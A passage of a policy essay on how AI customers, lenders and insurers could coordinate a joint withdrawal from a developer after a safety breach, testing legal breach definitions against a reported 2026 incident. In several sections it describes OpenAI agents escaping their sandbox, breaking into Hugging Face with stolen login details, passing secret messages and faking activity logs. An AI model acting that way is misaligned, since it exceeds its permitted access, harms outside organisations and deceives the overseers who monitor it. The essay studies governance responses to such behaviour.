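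Other experiments had broadly similar results. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2015), in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, report that every group succeeded when the threshold was known and that uncertainty generally made matters worse. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* finds that people still cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none. In *Climate Negotiations in the Lab*, groups that held a non-binding unanimous vote often agreed on the best total and kept to it despite an uncertain threshold, but groups that voted and couldn't agree did worse than groups that had no vote. A customers' association might therefore help, but a failed attempt to form one could make customers less willing to leave.

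These experiments test the effect of uncertainty about how many people must act when people can free ride. The same calculation applies to a developer. Suppose a customer provides 10% of the developer's revenue, would gain 5 from a successful sanction and would lose 2 by leaving. If the developer's breaking point could be anywhere within a 25-point range, such as a loss of 45% to 70% of revenue, the customer's departure raises the chance of success by at most 10/25, or 0.4. At 0.4, the expected gain is just enough to offset the loss from leaving. For a customer that provides 1% of revenue and has the same gain and loss, the range could be no wider than 2.5 points.

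Outsiders can't estimate a developer's breaking point that closely. News reports of OpenAI's revenue in the autumn of 2026 disagreed widely, and revenue is easier to measure than how long a developer can hold out. Giving smaller customers a benefit for leaving, such as a better reputation, would probably help more than improving the estimate.

The comparison is limited because the students had equal stakes and played the real game once, and a computer imposed the loss. Real customers could leave in stages and watch how the developer responds. The broken pledges are still a useful warning about campaigns that count promises to boycott, particularly if nobody knows how many people the campaign needs.

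### Would a vague rule make developers more careful?

Despite the problems described so far, a vague rule may lead a developer to leave a safety margin because it doesn't know where the line is. An exact rule encourages it to go right up to the line, like the ruler in Dragu and Polborn's model, who goes exactly as far as his officials will overlook.

In a simple example, a developer saves 1 for each unit of risk it takes, up to 125 units, and loses 40 if it crosses the line that triggers joint withdrawal. If the line is at exactly 100, the developer takes 100 units, because going to 125 would leave it with only 85 after the penalty. If the line could be anywhere from 90 to 110, the developer does best by stopping at 90, so the uncertainty makes it safer. But if the line could be anywhere from 75 to 125, the developer would have to stop at 75 to be sure of avoiding the penalty. It does better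 by taking all 125 units and accepting the penalty, which leaves it with 85, so the line no longer deters it.

Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments provide a rough test. The students faced a fixed penalty for missing an uncertain threshold, and a group acting together would have done best to contribute enough to clear the whole range. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155, groups contributed slightly more on average than when it was exactly 150, but the difference could easily be due to chance. With wider ranges, the penalty stopped deterring them, largely because each student paid the full cost of any extra contribution but shared the benefit with nine others.

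A developer that alone bears the penalty doesn't have that problem, so moderate vagueness might make it more careful. But if one company's accident would bring restrictions on all developers, they could behave more like the students, because each would save money by skipping tests while sharing the risk of a backlash with its rivals.

The case for vagueness also depends on the penalty staying the same size. A court can fine a company under a vague standard because it decides alone, after the event, but customers have to predict each other's decisions before they leave. If vagueness halves the chance that they withdraw together, the developer's expected loss falls from 40 to 20. Even if the line is somewhere between 90 and 110, the developer would then rather go to 125, which leaves it an expected 105 after the loss, than stop at 90. A rule that sets the line at exactly 90 would produce the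 caution that the vague line was meant to produce, without making customers doubt each other.

But a developer can also obey the letter of an exact line while taking the same risk in a way the line doesn't measure, so some openness in the wording is worth keeping.

### What has to be exact

When customers have to act, they need an exact answer to whether a breach has occurred. The rule needn't settle every case in advance if a known body will announce its decision to everyone at the same time. Joint withdrawal would be harder if each group received private assurances separately, or if several bodies might give different answers.

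The response has to be just as clear. If one company takes "withdrawal" to mean cancelling its contract by the end of the month, and another takes it to mean buying no new services, each could think the other has stayed. Schelling's students had to settle on both a place and an hour to meet in New York, and customers also need a date and a definition of leaving. A plain step, like the equal share of 15 chips, is easier for people to expect of each other than proportionate action.

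Students coordinated just as well when their loss was uncertain and could be anything from €10 to €20, so customers may not need to agree on exactly how much damage a breach could do. But they do need to agree that the damage is worth avoiding, because if they disagreed enough about its size, some of them would be unwilling to leave.

The number of departures needed can remain approximate for parties that benefit only by leaving, but it has to be much more precise for parties that would benefit even if they stayed. One way around this is for the parties to choose a number instead of trying to discover how large a loss the developer can survive. For example, large customers could agree that each will leave only once companies providing 60% of the developer's revenue are ready to leave. They would then all know how much participation their agreement requires. The developer might still survive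 a loss of 60%, so the chosen number would have to be high enough to make success likely but low enough to reach.

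## Existing definitions of an AI safety breach, tested on a real incident

Customers can't withdraw together over a safety breach unless they use the same definition of one. The campaign for international "red lines" on AI shows how hard it is to write that definition. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025 and endorsed by eleven Nobel laureates, urged governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. But its text contained no specific red lines, and the campaign gave examples only in a separate Q&A.

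### Whether a line has to stand out

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, objected that most of the examples had no clear trigger. To him, a red line is a threshold that prompts drastic government action when someone visibly crosses it. One example would prohibit AI systems that help to develop weapons of mass destruction, but existing models arguably do this. Another would prohibit systems that can copy or greatly improve themselves without human authorization. Models are getting better at this gradually, so no level is an obvious place to stop.

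Habryka also made up some terrible red lines, such as a ban on AI systems that threaten a large share of jobs, and argued that the campaign's wording did not distinguish its own examples from these. He expected conflict later because supporters had signed the same text with very different policies in mind.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, whose French AI safety centre CeSIA helped lead the campaign, replied that people can agree on a threshold even where no natural one exists. He argued that regulators did this for aviation and nuclear power by picking a threshold, which he gave as a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year, though they could have picked one ten times higher or lower. He said governments could agree on the principle of a red line for AI and let a technical body set and update the exact threshold. The campaigners left specific lines out of the text, he said, because they were unsure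 of the wording and because including one would probably have made the project fail.

Schelling's puzzle about the lost $16 supports Segerie's main point, since every player accepted a split that stood out only because the mediator had proposed it. A respected body could make an arbitrary AI threshold a focal point in the same way.

The comparison with aviation and nuclear power is weaker. Segerie's figure resembles a US benchmark for damage to a reactor's core, while aircraft designers usually have to show that a catastrophic failure condition has a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers can estimate these risks from records of how often pumps, valves and engines fail, but nobody has comparable records for a new AI model. An arbitrary number sets the threshold, but people also need to know whether a model exceeds it, and Habryka's objection still applies if nobody can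 measure that.

A vague definition can be partly made up for by naming who applies it. Segerie suggests banning the deployment of AI systems that have a "non-trivial" probability of killing everyone, with a panel of experts estimating the probability. Customers could follow the panel's answer without having to agree on what "non-trivial" means.

### What a usable definition has to settle

A definition that customers can act on must specify what kind of event counts, how serious it must be, what evidence is enough, who decides, by when, and what ends the breach. People often forget the last one. If customers leave and nobody knows what would bring them back, the developer gains little by fixing the problem.

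*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar test to laws that require companies to report serious incidents. Such a law needs someone to report to, an event that triggers the report, a time limit and a consequence for failing to report. Without a time limit, a company that hasn't reported can always claim it still intends to.

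*Rules versus Standards* (1992), by the legal economist Louis Kaplow, analyses how exact the wording of a law should be. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, settles what is allowed before anyone acts. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves this to whoever judges the case afterwards. Rules take more work to write, but standards take more work each time someone has to interpret them. Kaplow concluded that rules tend to suit frequent conduct and standards rare conduct.

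Joint withdrawal changes this calculation because so many parties have to interpret each incident. Suppose an exact definition of a breach takes 500 hours to write and a broad one takes 100. Each customer needs one hour to judge an incident under the exact definition and five under the broad one. The exact definition would make up for its extra 400 hours of writing after 100 judgments, which 50 large customers would reach after two incidents.

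Now suppose a panel spends 20 hours judging each incident under the broad definition, and each customer spends one hour reading its finding. The exact definition would then save time overall only after 20 incidents. A broad standard with a panel therefore suits failures nobody has seen before, while exact rules suit failures that keep happening.

AI agents probably act against outside systems often enough to justify an exact rule. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions by agents against real systems and people in ten test runs.

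### California and New York

California's law on frontier AI, known as SB 53, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which can take any of four forms:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury.
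- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't apply in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

*What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, a summary of the law, defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It lists three kinds of incident: help with weapons of mass destruction, autonomous crime and loss of control.

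The break-in at Hugging Face was an autonomous cyberattack, but it caused no known deaths or injuries. Hugging Face later requested $100 million worth of computing power. That request was not an estimate of losses, and it was only a tenth of the damage threshold. The incident therefore clearly does not meet the parts of the definition that depend on injury or damage.

The part about deception is much less clear. OpenAI's agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. That could count as deceiving the developer to get around its monitoring. The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* nevertheless reports that the law expressly excludes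 this kind of evaluation. If the exclusion doesn't apply, someone still has to decide whether the agents' behaviour showed a "materially increased" catastrophic risk.

At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A court could disagree. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. Wiener was running for Congress at the time and had an interest in defending the bill.

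Even if the intrusion had qualified, California's system might not have helped customers coordinate. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). But the reports are confidential, and people can't obtain them through public records requests (CalMatters, 2025). The state will publish an annual incident report from 2027, but only with anonymized and aggregated information. A bank might learn from it that developers had reported five incidents, but not whether its own supplier had reported any.

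The reporting form also includes a space for the developer to explain why an incident qualifies, according to the text of the law on CounselStack. A developer that decides an incident doesn't qualify doesn't have to fill in the form. The public can report incidents too, but outsiders seldom see what happens during a test.

New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The bill that the legislature originally passed used the term "safety incident", which included critical failures of a developer's technical controls that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people or causing $1 billion in damage. The intrusion would have been more likely to qualify under that bill, because OpenAI's agents had escaped its controls and attacked another company.

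### The European Union

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) criticizes this definition for excluding many harms that most people would call serious.

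Nobody died in the Hugging Face incident, and the platform isn't obviously critical infrastructure. The agents accessed customer datasets, which could infringe European data protection rights if the datasets contained personal information. The theft of login details and code may count as "serious harm to property", depending on how that phrase is interpreted. As noted earlier, the Act may not cover models that a company is still testing, although one of the models in the attack was already on sale.

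The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more helpful. It has a category for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, and gives signatories five days to make a first report, while the AI Act itself only requires them to report "without undue delay". A signatory would probably have reported the Hugging Face intrusion under the code, and the European Commission has confirmed that OpenAI reported incidents. But a report doesn't prove that a serious incident occurred, because a cautious developer may report an event that falls outside the legal definition.

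The Commission's AI Office receives reports about the most capable models, while national authorities receive reports about high-risk uses of AI. *A pragmatic classification framework* points out that none of these bodies is required to combine or publish the reports. As in California, customers could learn of an incident after everyone else.

Schwab and colleagues cite research that found the same three omissions in California's and the EU's systems. Neither system requires developers to report near misses, provides a way to treat an incident more seriously because the harm would be irreversible, or adds together related incidents that are each too small to count. Under SB 53, ten intrusions that each did $150 million in damage would fall short of the $1 billion threshold, although they did $1.5 billion in total.

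Other industries already have rules for some of these problems. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, 2026) points to EU financial rules that group together computer failures that share a root cause, and to aviation rules that require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame.

### OpenAI's definition of a dangerous model

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, defines capability levels instead of incidents. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Segerie quotes this definition as an example of a red line that is already operational. Once a model reaches that level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

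The intrusion was only weak evidence that the models had reached this level. KQED reports that the agents found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in an internal OpenAI service to get out. They also used stolen login details to break into Hugging Face. This shows some of the required ability, but a single unknown flaw isn't enough to establish what a model can do to many well-protected systems. The definition also doesn't give a number for "many".

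The framework's Critical level for self-improvement is easier to measure. One way to reach it is for a model to produce a new generation of AI in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. People could still disagree about what counts as a generation.

The table applies each definition to the Hugging Face intrusion. New York's results would match California's except for the deadline.

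| | California: injury or damage | California: deception | EU: serious incident | OpenAI: Critical cyber level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Did the intrusion involve what the definition covers?** | Yes, an autonomous cyberattack | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, exploiting an unknown flaw |
| **Was it serious enough?** | No | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| **Is it clear what evidence would settle this?** | Yes | No | No | No |
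| **Is it clear who decides?** | No | No | Yes, the AI Office, subject to the courts | Yes, OpenAI |
| **Is there a deadline?** | Yes | Yes | Only in the code of practice | No |
| **Is it clear what ends the breach?** | No | No | No | Yes, safeguards that OpenAI considers adequate |
| **Did the intrusion count?** | No | No clear answer | No clear answer | No clear answer |

California's injury and damage tests give a clear answer because people can count injuries and estimate costs. But under these tests, one of the most alarming AI incidents of 2026 doesn't count as an incident, so they would poorly match the judgment of anyone who worries about escaping agents. The other definitions might match that judgment better, but two careful readers could apply the same definition and reach opposite conclusions.

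### Capabilities, events and promises

Some of this confusion arises because people use "red line" to mean a dangerous ability, a harmful event or a broken promise, which call for different responses.

An evaluator can test for a dangerous ability before anyone gets hurt, but finding one isn't necessarily a reason to withdraw support. OpenAI acted responsibly when it announced that Astra had reached the Critical cyber level. If customers left whenever a developer made such an announcement, developers would have a reason to test less. It makes more sense to treat the ability as a reason for stronger safeguards, and to call it a breach if the developer carries on without them.

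Harmful events are usually easier to recognize, and customers who act on them can explain their reasons to others. But a definition that requires harm, such as 50 serious injuries, cannot prompt action until that harm has happened.

Broken promises can be breaches even if nobody is hurt. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public by claiming to run its tests under strict controls and constant oversight. These allegations make the intrusion part of a legal case even though state officials didn't consider it a critical safety incident. Judging a developer by its own commitments also avoids some of the argument over what counts as a breach, because the developer has already set the standard.

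But if a breach means only a broken promise, developers can avoid committing one by promising less, or nothing at all. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies' safety practices, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if they approached certain red lines, according to KQED. A public rule therefore needs some minimum requirements that developers can't remove.

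### Prohibitions without a way to detect breaches

Defining a breach by a strict prohibition doesn't help much if nobody can tell when someone has broken it. Schwab and colleagues examined AI rules in nineteen countries and the EU, none of which has a frontier developer. They found 127 prohibitions in laws, official guidance, national strategies and draft bills. Of the 39 that were absolute, 27 (69%) did not specify how to detect a breach, compared with 56% of all 127.

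The researchers explain that absolute prohibitions often appear in criminal laws or statements of ethical principles, which rely on complaints, ordinary policing or bad publicity to reveal violations. Conditional prohibitions more often appear in regulatory systems that already have inspectors and reporting duties.

More than half of the prohibitions that had some means of detection relied on the regulated party to monitor itself. Only 14% identified an outside monitor, and the other 30% or so didn't name a monitor.

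The survey also helps settle part of the argument between Habryka and Segerie. None of the prohibitions set a capability threshold at which it would take effect, so governments in this sample had not yet done what Segerie proposed. Ninety prohibitions concerned how people use AI, 24 what a system can do, and 13 harmful results. None covered offensive cyber capabilities.

Governments have described the danger of losing control of AI in different ways. The United Arab Emirates' ethical guidelines refer to AI systems that autonomously hurt or deceive people. The Australian state of New South Wales mentions limits on self-replication and an emergency off switch, while India's guidelines require human approval for critical actions. The EU's code of practice focuses on when a developer must not proceed. An international body that wanted a single definition would have to choose among these approaches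 or write its own.

Schwab and colleagues studied the text of the rules, not how authorities enforce them. Police might discover breaches of an absolute ban even if the law doesn't specify how, and an inspector named in a law might never visit. The survey therefore shows that the drafters of absolute prohibitions gave less thought to detection, but not that breaches of those prohibitions go undetected more often. It also leaves out the United States, China and military uses of AI.

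### A redrafted definition

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed a change to SB 53 that could be the starting point for a better definition. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wanted developers to monitor models in training and testing for "potential serious incidents". OpenAI described these as conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

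This is a reasonable description of what to watch for, but "could" makes it a poor definition of a breach. Almost any capable hacking model could bypass somebody's security. OpenAI's description also doesn't settle who decides or what happens next. A more usable version might look like this:

| Element | Proposed wording |
|---|---|
| **Event** | During training, testing or internal use, a developer's AI model gets past an access control on another organization's computer system without that organization's permission |
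| **Threshold** | The model reads, copies, changes or deletes non-public data, or runs commands. One system is enough, and there is no minimum damage. Intrusions with the same root cause count as one breach |
| **Evidence** | Records from either organization that link the intrusion to the developer's model, or the developer's written admission |
| **Who decides** | A majority of a five-member panel whose members have no financial ties to any AI developer. The panel publishes its reasons |
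| **By when** | The developer notifies the panel and the affected organization within 72 hours of linking its model to the intrusion. The panel publishes a finding within 14 days, and can extend this once by 30 days |
| **End** | The panel confirms that the access has stopped, and outside testers complete 3,000 runs of a repaired version of the original test without another intrusion |

This wording avoids the phrase "loss of control", which people interpret differently. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, objected to the phrase after the July intrusion. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes her arguing that the models were pursuing a task OpenAI had given them, with faulty rewards. Under the new definition, she and someone who thought the agents had gone rogue could agree that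 a breach had occurred.

The Hugging Face intrusion would clearly qualify, because the agents used stolen login details and copied private code. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents by 20 July, so it would have had to notify the panel by 23 July. Unless the panel needed an extension, customers would have had a finding by 6 August, almost three weeks before OpenAI published its technical report.

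The definition would probably also cover the Medicare intrusion and the three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July. Counting all of these as breaches could leave customers without an obviously better supplier, which would make withdrawal harder. If findings of a breach became routine, customers might also stop paying attention to them. A higher threshold would avoid this, but it would also let a developer treat small intrusions as harmless until one led to something worse.

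The required tests also leave some risk. If runs are independent, 3,000 runs without a failure would give 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 1,000 fails. At a rate of one in 1,000, a developer that ran 1,200 agents at once, roughly as many as were on the message board in July, could still expect about one intrusion. Agents that share information may also behave differently from agents that outsiders test one at a time.

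The definition deliberately covers only one kind of failure. It leaves out an agent that escapes onto the internet but doesn't enter a protected system, such as the unreleased OpenAI model that KQED says escaped its test environment and posted to the software-sharing site GitHub. It also leaves out criminals who use a model to break into a company, a chatbot that encourages suicide, and a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. A broader standard and a panel could cover some of these cases until they happened often enough to justify exact rules of their own.

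The definition also depends on someone finding the intrusion. OpenAI took about two months to discover what its model had done to Medicare's statistics service, and the 72 hours would have started only then. A developer with poor records might never link an intrusion to its model. The panel would need the power to examine a developer's logs without waiting for a report, and to treat missing logs as a breach.

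## Promises made in advance to withdraw, and their legal limits

Even if a breach is defined exactly, customers may decide to overlook one, because by the time they learn of it, the harm has happened and leaving would still cost them money. A developer that expects them to forgive it has little reason to fear their threats to leave. Customers can make those threats more believable by agreeing in advance to limit their freedom to overlook a breach.

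### Why customers forgive

Suppose a customer would lose 5 from a breach and 2 from leaving the developer. The chance of a breach this year is 50% if the developer doesn't believe the customer would leave after one, and 10% if it does. A threat to leave that the developer believes therefore reduces the customer's expected loss from a breach by 2, from 2.5 to 0.5.

Suppose the breach happens anyway. Leaving won't recover the 5 the customer has already lost, and would lose it another 2. If the customer thinks the developer won't repeat the breach, it gains nothing by leaving, so it stays. The developer can predict this, which puts the chance of a breach back at 50%.

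The customer could instead deposit 3 with a third party, which keeps the money if the customer stays after a breach. Staying would then cost 3 and leaving would cost 2, so the customer would leave. On average, this commitment costs the customer only 0.2, because there is a one-in-ten chance of having to spend 2.

A developer can undo the commitment by offering a credit of 1.5 to customers who stay, which reduces the net cost of staying to 1.5, less than the 2 it costs to leave. The deposit therefore has to exceed the cost of leaving plus the best offer the developer might make, or 3.5 in total. The customer must also be unable to get the deposit back just by asking, because any such promise is only as strong as the reluctance of whoever can waive it. If ten customers hold their deposits in a joint account, they may all want to return them after a breach, so none of them is committed.

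Buyers in Hadfield and Weingast's model don't need deposits to make them join a boycott, because a buyer who skips one loses the protection of all later ones. This gives buyers less reason to act when serious breaches are years apart.

### A pledge that depends on other signatures

A customer that promises to leave regardless of what others do may end up leaving alone. A conditional pledge removes this risk because it takes effect only if enough others sign.

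Suppose a developer has ten large customers and will give in if eight of them leave. Each customer gains 5 if the sanction succeeds, whether or not it took part, and loses 2 by leaving. Under the pledge, those who sign must leave after a breach, but only if at least eight have signed. After a breach, each customer's result depends on how many of the other nine signed:

| Others who signed | Result if it signed | Result if it didn't |
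|---|---|---|
| 6 or fewer | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 or 9 | 3 | 5 |

Signing never leaves a customer worse off than if nobody had signed, but the bottom row shows that free riding is still possible. If a customer thinks each of the others is 90% likely to sign, its expected payoff is 2.84 if it signs and 3.87 if it doesn't, so it would rather not sign. The two choices are equally good when each customer is about 80% likely to sign, and the pledge then reaches eight signatures about 69% of the time.

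The organisers could invite only eight customers and require all of them to sign, so that nobody could free ride. But if each were 90% likely to sign, the pledge would take effect only 43% of the time, and the developer could block it by winning over one customer. Alternatively, the organisers could invite all ten and reward those who take part. Help with switching worth at least 1.1 to each departing customer would make signing the better choice even if each were 90% likely to sign, and the pledge would then take effect 93% of the time.

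A pledge of this kind is also the clearest possible evidence of an agreement to boycott, which can be a legal problem.

### Contracts, loans, procurement and insurance

Ordinary business documents offer several other ways to arrange a withdrawal in advance:

| Device | Whom it binds | What triggers it | Who can waive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional pledge | Everyone who signed, once there are enough signatures | A breach under the public rule | Whoever the pledge names, or all signatories together |
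| Termination clause | The developer, which must let the customer go | A breach that the contract defines | The customer |
| Loan covenant | The developer, as borrower | A broken promise in the loan agreement | Usually lenders who hold most of the loan |
| Cross-default clause | The same borrower, under its other loans | A default on a different loan | The lenders of each loan, separately |
| Procurement condition | Public agencies and companies that bid for their contracts | Failure to meet the condition | A senior official, where the law allows it |
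| Insurance condition | The developer, as policyholder | A broken safety term in the policy | The insurer |

A termination clause gives a customer the right to leave but doesn't commit it to leaving. It can, however, make leaving cheaper. Suppose a company would gain 5 from a successful sanction and lose 4 by leaving, so its tipping belief is 0.8. If 1.5 of that loss is what it still owes under its contract, a clause that cancels the debt lowers its tipping belief to 0.5.

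Lenders have a better way to act together, through covenants. A covenant is a promise a borrower makes in a loan agreement, such as to keep a minimum amount of cash, and lenders could add one about safety. If the borrower breaks it, the lenders can usually vote on whether to demand early repayment, and the result binds them all. But most will vote to protect their money, and they may well waive the breach in return for a higher interest rate. The developer would then pay more for unsafe conduct but keep its funding.

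A cross-default clause lets a lender treat a default on another lender's loan as a default on its own. Suppose a developer has $15 billion in cash and owes $4 billion to each of ten lenders. It can afford to repay one of them, but if all ten loans have cross-default clauses, a default on one could lead to demands for $40 billion, and each lender has a reason to demand its money before the cash runs out. A milder version, called cross-acceleration, applies only once another lender has demanded early repayment, so a breach that the first lender forgives doesn't trigger it.

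Governments can put safety conditions in their tenders. US agencies can already bar a contractor from new federal contracts, normally for up to three years, but the head of an agency can make an exception for a compelling reason. The person deciding on the exception may therefore be the official who most wants to keep using the model. Requiring agency heads to publish their reasons would at least make it harder to grant exceptions quietly.

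In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) recommend that governments agree on red lines in advance and give themselves crisis powers with pre-defined trigger conditions, subject to democratic accountability. They expect a severe AI crisis to weaken resistance to action, as the Chernobyl disaster weakened resistance to nuclear safety rules. That may be true of a catastrophe, but the temptation to forgive the developer is probably greatest after a moderate breach, which alarms people briefly and leaves the product working.

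*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains that insurers can monitor a policyholder, make cover depend on its safety practices, and refuse to pay claims if it violates the terms. (Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it didn't fund the research.) An insurer saves money by finding a breach after an accident, so it is less likely than a customer to forgive one and more likely to allege one unfairly. If a breach ended cover for past incidents too, victims could lose their compensation. Ending cover only for future incidents avoids this.

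Losing insurance cover doesn't stop a developer from operating unless a law or its customers' contracts require it to be insured. Trout favours a legal requirement that would lead to a single specialised insurer for the catastrophic risks of a few large developers. He would prefer it to be a mutual, owned by its policyholders, and doesn't expect such an insurer to emerge without government intervention. A sole insurer could impose a withdrawal without having to coordinate with anyone else. But if the developers owned the insurer, each would help decide whether its rivals could stay in business.

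### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Unlike all these devices, Anthropic's promise to pause gave nobody outside the developer a say. The company had pledged to stop developing more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it removed the pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that pausing while less careful developers carried on wouldn't make the world safer. It promised instead to publish safety roadmaps and risk reports.

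Anthropic faced the same choice as a customer deciding whether to leave on its own. A developer that pauses alone loses business and, if its rivals take over its customers, may not reduce anyone's risk. That is a reasonable objection to an unconditional promise, but it also supports a conditional one, under which Anthropic would pause if named competitors did the same. A customer that had relied on the original pledge could not enforce it, because Anthropic could rewrite the policy at any time.

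### Mengesha's registry

Mengesha proposes a more formal system of promises in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, presented in 2026. He argues that developers' safety policies focus on preventing disasters and neglect what everyone should do when prevention fails. Preparation costs each company money while the benefits go to everyone, so companies do too little of it. He cites Barrett and Dannenberg's threshold experiments as evidence that uncertainty can destroy cooperation even among people who want to cooperate.

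His remedy is a Scenario Response Registry, which a public authority would run. An independent panel with rotating members would write a library of scenarios, such as a model copying itself out of a developer's control. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would then each file an if-then plan that states what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. The plans would be dated and follow a standard format so the authority could compare them and look for gaps.

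Filing a plan is easy, so Mengesha proposes penalties for ignoring it. An organization would post a bond or take out a form of insurance, which it would forfeit if the trigger occurred and it didn't act. An organization with a good plan could get lighter regulation, access to public computing or the right to bid for government contracts. The authority would also update each organization's score, which would affect how often auditors visited and how much capital the organization had to hold.

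The bonds might have to be very large. Anthropic has committed to pay Amazon an average of over $11 billion a year for computing. If Amazon promised to suspend Anthropic for 30 days after a breach, keeping that promise could cost it about $900 million in revenue, and a $10 million bond would hardly affect its decision. Smaller promises, such as a promise not to sell a developer more capacity, would need smaller bonds.

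Mengesha concedes many obstacles. Companies like to keep their intentions vague to help them bargain with regulators and rivals. Triggers lose credibility if they are too sensitive and let harm build up if they are not sensitive enough. Organizations may file plans they can't or won't carry out, or treat filing a plan as sufficient preparation. Regulated companies could try to narrow the list of scenarios, while officials could try to widen it to gain power. He also thinks a global registry is unrealistic because governments distrust one another, and suggests starting with single countries, pairs of allies or particular industries. He argues that it is better to have an imperfect registry now than to wait for a perfect one, even though nobody can guarantee compliance without strong enforcement.

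Mengesha says the filings would create common knowledge, but he also suggests that only the authority and relevant organizations might see them. That would limit their use for joint withdrawal, because a hospital that can't read Amazon's plan is no better able to predict what Amazon will do. Investors and ordinary customers also aren't among the groups he expects to file. Publishing the trigger and the promised action, while keeping technical details secret, would solve much of this.

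### When leaving together is illegal

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. These can include group boycotts, in which several parties agree not to deal with another party. A company can normally stop buying from a developer for almost any reason, but if ten companies agree to stop, they may have to defend the agreement in court.

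Courts are most hostile to boycotts that help competitors shut out a rival. A hospital, a bank and an airline don't compete with OpenAI, so a court would probably weigh the harms and benefits of their agreement to withdraw. If Google or Microsoft joined them, the same boycott could look like an attempt to eliminate a competitor, even if everyone involved was sincere about safety.

A plaintiff that wins such a case receives three times its damages and can recover the whole amount from any one participant. If a joint withdrawal cost a developer $1 billion, a single large customer might have to pay $3 billion. With a 1% chance of losing in court, the expected liability would be $30 million.

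Political boycotts have more legal protection than boycotts for economic gain. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), Black residents of a Mississippi county had boycotted white merchants to demand racial equality. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected the nonviolent parts of the boycott, even though the merchants lost business. In 1990, the Court refused to protect lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly stopped representing poor defendants until the city paid them more. It distinguished the two cases because the lawyers wanted an economic benefit for themselves.

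Consumers who cancelled ChatGPT over a military contract resemble the Mississippi residents whose civil rights boycott the Supreme Court protected in NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware. Companies demanding a safer product for their own use are closer to the lawyers in FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association, who refused new cases until their pay was raised and were denied that protection. The customers with the strongest selfish reason to leave are the most likely to do so, but their action is also the least likely to be constitutionally protected, which is a problem for anyone planning a joint withdrawal.

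Investors also face disclosure rules. Shareholders who act together to buy, hold, vote or sell a listed company's voting shares generally have to file a public report within five business days if their combined holding is more than 5%. Six funds with 1% each could trigger this rule by agreeing to sell after a breach. They could still sell, but other shareholders could read the report and sell first. The rule applies to Anthropic now that its shares are listed, but not to OpenAI, which is still private. Regulators have more freedom because antitrust law largely exempts coordination between government bodies.

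### Advertisers and asset managers

Recent lawsuits have tested joint withdrawals in two other industries. Some concern the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), which members of the World Federation of Advertisers founded in 2019 to keep advertisements away from harmful content. The social media company X claimed that advertisers had used GARM to organise a boycott after Elon Musk bought the platform. Other lawsuits allege that asset managers used their shareholdings in coal companies to reduce coal output for the sake of the climate.

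| Who sued | What they alleged | Latest outcome |
|---|---|---|
| X, against the federation and major brands | They jointly withheld billions of dollars in advertising | A judge dismissed the case in March 2026. X settled with the federation in July but is appealing against the brands |
| Federal Trade Commission and eight states, against advertising agencies | The agencies imposed a common "brand safety" standard | The agencies settled in 2026 |
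| Thirteen states, against BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard | They coordinated to cut coal production, which raised energy prices | Vanguard settled in February 2026. A judge narrowed the case against the other two in November |

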